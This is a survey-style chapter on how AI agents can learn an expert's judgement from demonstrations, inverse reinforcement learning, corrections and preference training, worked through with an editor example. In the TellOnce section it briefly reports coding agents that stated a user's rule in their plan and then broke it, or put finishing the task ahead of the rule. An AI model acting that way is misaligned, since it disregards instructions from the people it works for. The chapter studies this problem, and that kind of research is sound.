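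The agent attempted each task three times in each format and passed if it succeeded at least twice. For 42 of the tasks the instructions were precise, and demonstrations made no significant difference. The pass rate was between 85.7 and 88.1 per cent with or without them. The other 43 had vague instructions, such as to make a slide look more professional:

| Demonstration | Vague tasks passed, out of 43 | Pass rate |
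|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 76.7% |
| Flat list | 37 | 86.0% |
| Flat list with labels | 37 | 86.0% |
| Hierarchical | 39 | 90.7% |
| Hierarchical with notes and labelled values | 39 | 90.7% |

Xing and colleagues conclude that developers should group recorded actions under headings, but their evidence for demonstrations is stronger than their evidence for headings. The agent did significantly better with the hierarchical format than with no demonstration (p = 0.031). The hierarchical format beat the flat list on only two tasks, and Xing and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison. The agent had passed both of those tasks without any demonstration, failed them with the flat list, and passed them again with the headings. The six tasks that it could do only with a demonstration were the same in both formats. So the headings seem to have prevented a little confusion without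 teaching the agent anything more. They are still worth using because they take almost no effort to add.

Two of the precise tasks show a risk of copying in general. Their demonstrations included colours or screen positions that didn't fit the task. The agent passed both tasks every time without a demonstration and failed every time with one, whatever the format.

The experiment also didn't test whether the agent could match one person's taste. For the vague tasks, the marking program accepted any reasonable change, so a slide could pass even if it didn't look the way the person who recorded the demonstration would have wanted.

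### Learning from recorded computer use

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that people can teach by doing a task in their web browser. Alloy records the user's actions and details of each page, and a language model groups the actions into sub-tasks. These appear as boxes in a diagram, which the user can rearrange or edit to change the instructions. When the user runs the workflow, a separate agent carries out each sub-task. Someone who has compared one phone's specifications, price and reviews can save the workflow and later ask for the same comparison of a different phone.

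Twelve people tried Alloy on three kinds of task: writing a social media post, planning a trip, and collecting news about changes to US visa rules. Each person did one task by demonstration in Alloy, one by writing prompts for a single agent, and one by building a workflow by hand. Nine of the twelve were satisfied with the first result from a demonstration, compared with seven for prompts and ten for workflows built by hand. All twelve later adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

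Only four people tried each combination of task and method, so we can't conclude much from these numbers. Demonstrations led to more successes than prompts on the social media task (four against one), fewer on trip planning (two against three), and the same number on the visa task. Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that demonstrations are most useful for harder tasks, and users' ratings support this. On the two harder tasks, users rated their overall experience 6.1 out of 7 with demonstrations and 4.0 with prompts. People seem to have found it easier to show the system what they wanted than to describe it in a prompt, whether or not the first result was better.

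The diagram was meant to let users catch misunderstandings, but only two of the twelve noticed it changing while they worked. An editor with a deadline would probably look at it even less. She would have to check afterwards whether "open the appendix, find the sample size, return the report" is a fair description of what she did. That description leaves out her comparison of the sample with the title, which she made in her head without clicking anything.

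Two other systems, both from 2025, use similar material. LearnAct extracts knowledge from demonstrations on phone apps, and AdaptAgent uses a few human demonstrations to adapt web agents to new domains. According to Xing and colleagues, these systems are meant to improve an agent's performance, which is different from matching one person's choices. Li and colleagues warn that logs of recorded work may contain passwords and private pages, and an employee may not have agreed to be recorded.

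### How much a personal model adds

Chess offers a better measure of what an agent gains by learning to imitate one person. Websites keep the moves of millions of players, so researchers can compare a predicted move with the one a player made. Maia, a general model, predicts what a typical player of a given strength will do. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned Maia separately for each of 400 players on the site Lichess. They tested it on games it hadn't seen, leaving out the opening moves, which players tend to repeat.

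| Games by the player | General model: moves predicted | Personal model: moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal models' predictions were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate on average. But for players with only 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the model memorised too much from so few games. Tang and colleagues estimate that a typical person would need about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games.

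Maia4All needs far less data from each person. It starts with a general model trained on a large pool of players with long records, which learned a short list of numbers describing how each one plays. For a new player, the system finds the most similar players in the pool, blends their numbers, and adjusts the blend to fit the new player's games. With only 20 games, this raised the share of correct predictions from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. Using 500 games, 25 times as many, added only another half a point, bringing it to 53.7 per cent.

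Twenty games contain about 800 usable positions, which is more decisions than the editor's two hundred verdicts. She also has no pool of comparable editors with long public records. An institute with several editors could try a similar approach on a small scale, but nobody knows whether a few editors would be enough.

These gains may look small partly because nobody could predict every move. The same player may choose differently in the same position on another day, so even a perfect model of her would be wrong quite often. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on matching moves because it doesn't account for this natural variation. General models have also improved. *Amadeus* (2026) cites a figure of 57.1 per cent for Maia-3, a newer one. The tests may not be comparable, but that is about as high as most of the personal models from 2020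 scored. This suggests that a stronger general model can predict some of the moves that seem to reflect personal style when a weaker one misses them.

An individual style can still be easy to recognise. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the player 98 per cent of the time by checking whose personal model best predicted the moves. Much of this accuracy came from openings. With ten games, they were right 86 per cent of the time using all the moves, but only 11 per cent of the time using only later moves. So an agent could write notes that everybody at the institute would take for the editor's, and still reach her verdict only slightly more often than a general model would.

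The personal models also reproduced each player's mistakes. The researchers identified players slightly more accurately when they used only bad moves. This is useful to a chess coach, who wants to know what a pupil gets wrong, but an editor wouldn't want an agent to copy the mistakes she makes when approving work on a Friday evening.

### What copying cannot show

Recordings don't include the reasons for an expert's actions, and an agent can learn to predict those actions very well from the wrong cues. Suppose the editor always opens her template for return notes a few seconds before she returns a report. An agent trained on her screen recordings could predict nearly every return from the open template alone. When it worked by itself, it would have to decide whether to open the template, but it would have learned nothing about how to make that decision.

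People who built the early clones ran into this problem. Bratko (1997) argued that understanding what a skilled operator is doing and why requires describing the skill in terms of goals, plans, and the causes and effects of actions, which the usual clones didn't do. Li and colleagues say much the same about current systems, including their own, which mainly capture how people act and leave out the context that makes the actions appropriate. They suggest recording speech and eye movements, and having the agent ask questions. If the editor talked while she worked, she could say that she was comparing the sample with the title, although her account would have the same gaps as an interview.

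An agent also has no actions to copy in a situation the expert has never faced. For example, the editor's files contain no verdict on a single-county report with an accurate title. More recordings will help only if they include such a case.

Knowing the expert's goals makes it easier to handle new cases. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, returned to the flight simulator with a system that learned separately which goals a pilot set and how the pilot used the controls to reach them. It could reuse what it had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. They also had to correct for human reaction times, because a pilot's hand moves slightly after the event that prompted it. An editor's delays are longer and less regular. For example, she may return a report on Tuesday because of something she read on Monday.

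When the institute publishes its first interactive map, her files will contain no clicks for the agent to repeat. If the agent knows that she opens the appendix to find out how far the data reach, it can look for the same information about the map's data. To learn her aim, it would have to ask her or infer it from her past choices.

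## Can an expert's aims be inferred from their choices?

A colleague who sees the editor send back three reports that have inflated titles will soon guess what she cares about. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to compute this kind of guess. An IRL program starts with an expert's recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning program starts with a reward function and searches for the policy that earns the most reward.

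### How choices narrow down the possible aims

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert always acts in the best way for her reward function, and asked which reward functions are consistent with her behaviour. The value of a situation *s* is its own reward plus the value of whatever is likely to follow:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

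P is the probability of each next situation s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the expert's action a* is the best one available, no other action can lead to better situations on average. So, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the following must hold for every other action *a*:

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Each choice can therefore rule out some reward functions. Suppose the editor values publishing a sound report at *x*, publishing a seriously flawed one at −*y*, and returning a report at 0. She returns a report that she thinks has a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw. For her, the expected value of publishing it must be at most 0, so 0.8*x* − 0.2*y* ≤ 0, and *y* is at least 4*x*. She publishes another report that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, so *y* is at most 19*x*. If she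 also returned a report at 11 per cent and published one at 9 per cent, that would narrow *y* to between about 8 and 10 times *x*.

However, *x* = *y* = 0 also satisfies all these conditions, because someone who values nothing has no reason to prefer one decision to another. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the expert's policy look most clearly better than the alternatives, which a computer can find efficiently. But nothing in the editor's files shows that her own values are the ones that make her choices look most clear-cut.

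The expert is also inconsistent. If she publishes one report and returns another with the same faults, a model that assumes she always chooses perfectly can account for both decisions only if she doesn't mind whether such reports are published or returned.

### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way for an agent to act well without identifying the true reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For an editor, the features might be the number of unsupported claims that reach print and the days of delay. If μ is the expected total of each feature under a policy, the policy's value is w·μ, so an agent whose totals are close to the expert's will do about as well as she does, whatever her weights are.

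Their algorithm works like this:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

At the end, a suitable random mixture of the collected policies comes close to the expert's totals. A person can instead look through the policies and choose one.

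Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations are enough:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k / δ)

Here *k* is the number of features, ε is the acceptable shortfall, and δ is the chance of failure. For single decisions with three features, a shortfall of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,900 reports. The editor has only two hundred verdicts on file, but the formula covers the worst case, and the paper's experiments needed far less data.

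In one experiment, a researcher drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The policy learned from each demonstration resembled it. Two of the styles had the same collision score, 0.06. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back on to hit cars, and the largest inferred weight reported was on collisions (0.11). In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, and the inferred weights were 0.81 on the middle lane and 0.01 on collisions. So the method could distinguish a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care, although Abbeel and Ng say their theory doesn't guarantee that the weights are right.

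They argue that a reward function is the most transferable description of a task. Copying a sequence of steering movements fails on a highway because the traffic is different every time, but the aim of avoiding collisions still applies. The editor's aims would carry over to the interactive map in the same way.

A program can easily count lanes and collisions in driving, but an agent needs some judgement to recognise unsupported claims before it can count them. In another of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when it knew in advance which features mattered. In an interview, the editor could list the features that matter in her work, even if she couldn't say how much weight each one has.

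### Allowing for inconsistency

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect expert with one who usually, but not always, chooses what she values more. If ζ is a path, meaning a complete sequence of situations and actions, its probability is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ holds the path's feature totals, θ holds the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many other formulas would match the expert's feature totals. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

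Training chooses the weights that make the *m* recorded paths most probable, by maximising the average log-likelihood:

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ log P(ζᵢ | θ)

The slope of this function is the expert's average feature totals, f̃, minus the totals that the current weights predict. A simple update rule moves the weights a small step, η, in that direction:

θ ← θ + η (f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ)

If the expert's paths contain more of a feature than predicted, that feature's weight goes up. When the predicted and actual totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

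Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given the start and destination, the predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's route on 53.0 per cent of trips. A model that always predicted the fastest route did so on 43.1 per cent, and an earlier IRL method on 46.6 per cent. The weights describe the drivers as a group. The researchers suggest that route recommendations could be personalised by observing a single user, but these results don't show how well that would work.

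### Two explanations for the same forty decisions

Suppose the editor has decided whether to return each of forty reports, and returning any of them would have taken an extra day. She returned ten of the twenty reports that had one unsupported claim and fifteen of the twenty that had two.

With only two options, and the value of publishing set to zero, the maximum-entropy formula becomes

P(return) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·claims − b·days)))

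Here *a* is how much she minds an unsupported claim and *b* is how much she minds a day's delay. If both start at zero, the formula predicts that she will return 20 reports containing 30 unsupported claims in total. She actually returned 25 reports containing 40 such claims, so the first update raises *a*. It also makes *b* negative, as if she liked delay, because she returned more reports than predicted, but later updates correct this. *a* and *b* both settle at ln 3, or about 1.1. If returning a report causes a day's delay, the chance that she returns it is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, when it has one unsupported claim, and 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent, when it has two.

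If this trade-off explains her choices, she tolerates some unsupported claims because she also wants to avoid delay. An agent acting on her values would return every report with two unsupported claims. It could publish those with one, since one claim matters as much to her as one day of delay. The agent would then publish 20 unsupported claims, the same number as she does, but with 20 days of delay instead of 25. By the formula's values, it would do slightly better than she does.

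But perhaps she would never knowingly publish an unsupported claim, and notices each one with probability 0.5. She would then return a report with one such claim half the time, and a report with two three quarters of the time, since she would miss both in a quarter of cases. This missed-claims explanation fits the forty decisions exactly as well, but under it the agent should return all forty reports, which would take 40 days.

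| Situation | She weighs claims against delay | She misses half the claims |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, one-day delay | 50% returned | 50% returned |
| Two claims, one-day delay | 75% | 75% |
| Three claims, one-day delay | 90% | 87.5% |
| One claim, two-day delay | 25% | 50% |
| One claim, one-day delay, someone points it out | 50% | 100% |
| No unsupported claims, one-day delay | 25% | 0% |

More evidence of a similar kind would help little, because telling the explanations apart with 90 per cent reliability would require about a thousand reports with three claims each. Twenty reports with one claim and a two-day delay each would do nearly as well. If the agent chose the trade-off explanation whenever the expert returned seven or fewer of the twenty, it would be right almost nine times out of ten.

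Pointing out the claim is even quicker. If she had simply been missing claims, she would now return every report. If the trade-off explanation is right, she has only a 1 in 32 chance of returning five in a row.

In the last row of the table, the trade-off formula predicts that she returns a quarter of the reports that have nothing wrong with them. If she never does this, the formula is wrong, but she could still be weighing claims against delay in some other way. It is also unclear what *b* measures. Every return in the data caused a delay of exactly one day, so *b* could measure her dislike of writing to authors rather than the delay. In that case, she would still return 50 per cent if the delay were two days, as the missed-claims explanation also predicts.

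### Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from errors

Even the best of these tests relies on assumptions about how the editor works. If she returned only 25 per cent of reports when the delay was two days, the missed-claims explanation could still be true if she reads late reports less carefully. If she returned every report after someone pointed out the claim, she might just have wanted to avoid looking careless.

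Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They divide an expert into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns her aims into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, the policy π = p(R). For any reward function at all, there is some planner that would produce the observed policy. Three absurd explanations of the editor always work:

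- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave as she does.
- What she wants in each situation is to do exactly what she does there.
- She wants the opposite of that, and always makes the worst available choice.

Each of these explanations fits every decision she has ever made, and would fit any she made in future. They are also very simple, so a scientist couldn't reject them in the usual way, by preferring a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a program that reproduces the editor's behaviour, each absurd explanation needs only a little extra code. It also takes almost no extra code to reverse a sensible explanation, by giving her the opposite aims and assuming she chooses whatever serves them worst. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether she is trying to keep unsupported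 claims out of print or get them in.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how often she misses a claim, how much worse she is on Fridays, and how far an author's reputation sways her. This part is a conjecture, supported by examples from psychology. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

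People work out each other's aims every day and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. An agent needs some too, and its designers have to supply them. Even the modest assumption that professionals rarely aim for the opposite of what they achieve would rule out the most absurd explanations of the editor's choices, but it would not be enough to choose between the two explanations in the table.

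Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help reveal their aims. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. If she wants to win money, she may call because her cards make a win likely. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may call because his confidence suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. The action is the same for these opposite aims, but the reasoning differs, since she works from the cards in one case and from Bob's behaviour in the other. Similarly, if a log showed that the editor had searched for a claim's source, found nothing and published the report anyway, it would be hard to argue that she had missed the claim.

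### Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Some ambiguity would remain even if the editor never made a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways to change a reward function without changing which policies are better than others. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

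Φ gives each situation a number of points, and the agent gains or loses the difference as it moves between them. Suppose a report has 0 points when unopened, 3 once the editor has read its appendix, and 0 again once she has decided on it. If γ is 1, she gains 3 points for reading the appendix and loses them when she decides. The total is unchanged, so the best policy is too. But anyone who looked only at the first step would think that reading the appendix was one of her aims.

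Shaping is harmless as long as the agent uses the whole function. Another kind of change to the function can cause trouble later. Suppose one in ten reports with a certain weakness leads to a public complaint. The editor may mind the complaint, with a penalty of 10, or she may mind publishing the weak report, with a penalty of 1 whether or not anyone complains. The average penalty per weak report is 1 either way, so she makes the same choices. Then the institute puts its reports behind a paywall, and complaints fall to one in twenty weak reports. The average penalty drops to 0.5 if she minds complaints but stays at 1 if she minds the weakness itself. An agent that had learned the wrong version would now be too lenient or too strict, although it had matched her perfectly before.

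Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given setting only if they differ by shaping, a positive scaling factor, a redistribution of reward between outcomes that leaves the expected reward unchanged, or some combination of these. So a recovered reward function may transfer better than a copied habit, but if the odds of each outcome change, a perfect match with past behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will transfer.

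### When the model of the expert is wrong

Most IRL programs use one of three models of the expert. In the first, she chooses perfectly. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, she is more likely to take an action the more it is worth. The third, maximum causal entropy, is closely related to Ziebart's formula. Skalse and Abate point out that real people are far more complicated than any of these models.

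Two reasonable models of inconsistency can imply different preferences from the same choices. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one that applies the noise separately at each step. Suppose the editor can publish a report, return it for a new title, or return it for more data, and values all three equally. If she first decides whether to return it and then decides why, the step-by-step model predicts that she publishes half the time, while Ziebart's model predicts a third. If she does publish half of the reports and returns a quarter for each reason, the step-by-step model implies that she has no preference, while Ziebart's model implies that she prefers publishing to either alternative by ln 2, or about 0.7.

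Skalse and Abate show that a wrong model does no harm if, roughly, the expert behaves as that model predicts for some reward function equivalent to hers. If the agent misjudges only how erratic the editor is, all its weights will be too large or too small by the same factor, and it will still rank policies correctly. If she misses half the claims, however, her behaviour matches the trade-off formula with *a* = *b* = ln 3, and those weights are not equivalent to her real aims. The agent would then infer the wrong aims however much data it had.

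*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews attempts to build more realistic models of behaviour. Some allow for people who avoid risk, or who give too much weight to the immediate future. For example, an editor who gives the immediate future too much weight might plan on Monday to send back a difficult report, then publish it on Friday to avoid an awkward phone call. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Modelling psychology realistically is therefore worth some effort, even though no model will ever be completely right.

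The same problem arises when language models learn from preference pairs. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers one output to another uses the same curve as the editor's example, but with a difference in scores instead of claims and days. If raters choose the firmer summary of the flood report because they missed the survey's limits, training treats their mistake as a preference for firm summaries.

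### What the records leave out

The agent may also be wrong about which options the editor had. Suppose the institute's director had ordered the editor to publish five of the 10 one-claim reports that went out. The editor then had a free choice about only 15 of the 20, and returned 10 of those, or 67 per cent. An agent without information about the orders would put her return rate at 50 per cent and overestimate her tolerance. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that mistakes about an expert's available options can sometimes be catastrophic for this kind of inference.

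The count of unsupported claims may also be wrong. Perhaps a program counted them, and the editor considers only half of them unsupported. If she returns every report with a claim she considers unsupported, she'll again return 50 per cent of the reports with one counted claim and 75 per cent of those with two. In this case she is neither tolerant nor careless, and the agent should correct its idea of what counts as support. Pointing out the claims wouldn't change her decisions, because she has already read them and found half of them acceptable. A longer delay wouldn't change her decisions either.

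### What could help

The most direct remedy is to observe the expert in more varied conditions. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that combining behaviour from several settings can reduce the ambiguity in a reward function. The editor's files may already contain such variation, for example if the institute published some reports to a fixed deadline and others when they were ready. A change in the length of delays would then show whether she cares about delay at all. This method works best when the agent has roughly the right model of how she makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that extra settings don't necessarily help when her errors are also unknown.

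An agent can also ask the editor whether she had seen a particular claim when she published the report. Her answer would help distinguish tolerance from carelessness, and the question is easier to answer than a general one about her standards. But Armstrong and Mindermann caution against relying entirely on people's judgements of their own rationality. They cite studies in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. It would make sense to ask the editor about several specific reports, soon after each decision, and check whether her answers agree.

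Another approach is to measure her mistakes separately, in cases where everyone knows what she wants. With her consent, the institute could plant obvious errors in reports not meant for publication. Weber and Taneja recommend occasional planted checks to see whether a reviewer is still paying attention. If she caught only half of the planted errors, the explanation that she had missed the claims would become more plausible. However, she might miss arithmetic errors and unsupported claims at different rates. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

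Weber and Taneja's 2026 system avoids some of the problem by relying only partly on observation. It is limited to work done through text, and during a structured introduction, a professional helps choose the qualities it uses to score its output. This gives the agent a list of what matters before it sees any decisions, though the list can only include what the professional thought to mention.

The expert can also choose to teach the agent. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward is. The person may do better by showing the robot what she wants than by doing the task in the way that would be best if she were alone. The robot has a reason to find out what she wants, because its own reward depends on it.

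In ordinary work, the editor would publish a report with one minor unsupported claim and say nothing. As a teacher, she could add a note: "Seen, but not worth a day." If she published such claims only because she missed them, she would never publish one she had noticed, so one note could settle what might otherwise take twenty decisions. She could also show the agent two single-county surveys, one with the county in its title and one without, and return only the second. She wouldn't need to state the rule, but she would have to realise that the agent didn't know it. The agent would also need to know that she was teaching, or it might conclude that the institute receives a great many single-county surveys.

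An agent can be useful before it has settled every question about an expert's aims. If a report has two unsupported claims and returning it would cause a one-day delay, the expert would want it returned whether she weighs such claims against delay or never knowingly publishes them. The agent can therefore recommend returning it. If there is only one unsupported claim, the two aims could lead to different decisions, so the agent should show her the claim and ask.

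## What do an expert's corrections teach an agent?

If the agent compares its own draft with one of the editor's finished reports, most of the differences won't matter to her. But when she edits the agent's draft, nearly all the differences are changes she thought worth making, so they show where the draft falls short. Like the labels in DAgger, her corrections also address situations that the agent's own actions led to.

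Suppose the agent proposes the title "Rents outpace wages nationwide" for a report whose data come from six cities. The editor changes it to "Rents outpace wages in six cities". The agent's developers can use this edit in three ways.

Suppose an expert replaces "nationwide" in a title with the names of the places the data cover. Developers can turn that edit into a rule that the agent reads before it writes another title: if the data don't cover the whole country, name the places they do cover. A person or, more often, a language model has to infer the reason for the edit and how widely it applies. The rule "never write 'nationwide'" would also explain the edit, but it would be wrong for a national survey.

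An expert's correction can be turned into a rubric item, such as "The title claims nothing about places outside the data". A model then marks each new draft pass or fail on that item, which can catch a bad title even when the agent has read the rule and ignored it. Writing the item requires guessing the reason for the correction, and some standards are hard to phrase as a yes-or-no question.

Or they can store the two titles as a preference pair, with hers marked as better, and train the agent on it. Nobody has to state a reason, which helps if the editor couldn't give one. But a single pair fits every possible explanation of the edit, so the agent needs many pairs to learn which explanation is right.

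### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, gave an early formal account of learning from edits. In their framework, PRELUDE, the agent writes something, the user edits it, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the edit distance. The edit distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's version into the user's. The agent tries to minimize the total penalty over many tasks.

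Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the model's parameters alone and learns descriptions of what the user likes:

1. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents (one or five of them in the experiments).
2. A language model merges the preferences it inferred from those documents into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The agent writes its draft with that description in the prompt.
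4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit distance is above a threshold, the model infers a new preference that would explain the edit. If not, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the user. The simulated user had a hidden preference for each type of document, such as a question-and-answer style for film reviews. Without learning, the summaries needed 48,269 token edits in total. The best version of CIPHER cut this by just under a third, to 32,974. For emails, the total fell by 73 per cent, from 31,103 to 8,391. When the agent knew the hidden preferences, the summaries needed 6,573 token edits and the emails 1,851.

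Looking up similar documents was important. When agents inferred one preference for all documents, their summaries needed more editing than those of an agent that learned nothing. The editor might want a two-line note for a regular contributor and a full explanation for a first-time author, so an agent that applied either preference to everyone could easily make more work for her.

The threshold is a problem because an edit's length is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "nationwide" to "in six cities" takes three word edits, while deleting a 20-word pleasantry takes twenty. With a threshold of five, CIPHER would treat the first change as approval and the deletion as a complaint.

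### What happens with real people

Gao and colleagues also had three people edit outputs from CIPHER and from the agent that was given the preferences. The editors left 60 per cent of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of the other agent's. However, the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so this didn't test whether CIPHER could learn a person's own standards.

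In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the experiment, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. The baseline agent learned nothing, a second was given up to five previous drafts with their edited versions, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences. In the simulation, both learning agents beat the baseline after one edit and then stopped improving.

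Thirty people each edited ten summaries. The agent given past edits didn't improve significantly. The agent given the running list did (p = 0.003), but everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences with little rephrasing, and Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result. They conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

The researchers think GPT-4o was easier to learn from because its edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's. It also rewrote more, and its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. But the human participants were writing for an assigned audience in a paid half-hour study or for course credit, and the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 who finished, for rushing or leaving the first summary unchanged. An editor whose name is on the report would probably take more care. Even so, the experiment is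 a good reason to be cautious about results from simulated users, which make up much of the evidence on learning from edits.

### Remembering a correction and acting on it

An agent can remember a correction and still make the same mistake. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a correction. From these they made 19 test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files. They ran six models with different kinds of help:

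| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain words | 54.0% |
| All the rules in plain words | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and checks during the work | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Checking the work helped considerably, but the criteria in the last row covered the same preferences as the final test, so those agents had a fairly good idea of what they would be graded on.

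TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, tests each check before using it. For the editor's title rule, one model would write examples of titles that follow the rule, titles that break it, and titles to which it doesn't apply. A separate call to a model would label them without access to the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every example. If no reliable check is possible, TellOnce keeps a clear rule as advice but doesn't use an ambiguous one.

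In a larger test with simulated users, adding checks and revisions to the same written rules reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate from 49.8 to 34.7 per cent on one set of tasks. For travel planning, where written rules already worked well, the rate fell only from 14.3 to 13.6 per cent.

### Training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the model's parameters using preference pairs. Let *x* be the task, *y*⁺ the editor's version and *y*⁻ the agent's draft. The loss for one pair is

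L(θ) = −log σ(β [log (π_θ(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (π_θ(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*))])

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The number β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour.

The formula comes from the one for raters' choices, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose we want a policy that earns high scores, *r*, without straying far from π_ref. The best such policy is

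π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

where Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log (π*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + β log Z(*x*)

The last term is the same for both versions of a task, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Developers can therefore train the model on the pairs without first building a separate model to score outputs.

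Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of "in six cities" and halves the probability of "nationwide", the expression in square brackets becomes ln 4 and the loss falls to about 0.22. But the loss depends only on the difference, so training could also reduce it by making both titles less likely, as long as the probability of "nationwide" fell by a larger factor. The agent might then write a third title that the editor has never seen.

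### Thirty people and six hundred tasks

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported how well agents learned from real people's corrections. They call their method test-time adaptation through human-agent interaction (TAHI). The team came mainly from universities, with one member from Handshake AI, and recruited some of the participants through Handshake's talent network. A research grant from Tinker, the training service they used, supported the work on weight adaptation.

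Fifteen computer science PhD students each wrote 20 abstracts with an agent, working from the titles and introductions of well-regarded papers. Another 15 people, with backgrounds in data analysis, each made 20 charts. In each group, five people worked with an agent that adapted its context, five with one that adapted its weights, and five with one that didn't adapt. So only 20 of the 30 people, and 400 of the 600 tasks, involved an agent that was learning as it went.

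In each session, the agent planned the task and produced a draft. The person corrected the draft through messages or direct edits and asked for new attempts until the result was good enough. The agent adapted between sessions.

For context adaptation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of the session and updated two files. It merged new facts and preferences into a memory file, trying to keep the file about the same length, and rewrote a skill file as a numbered procedure. Both files were in plain language, so the person could read and correct them.

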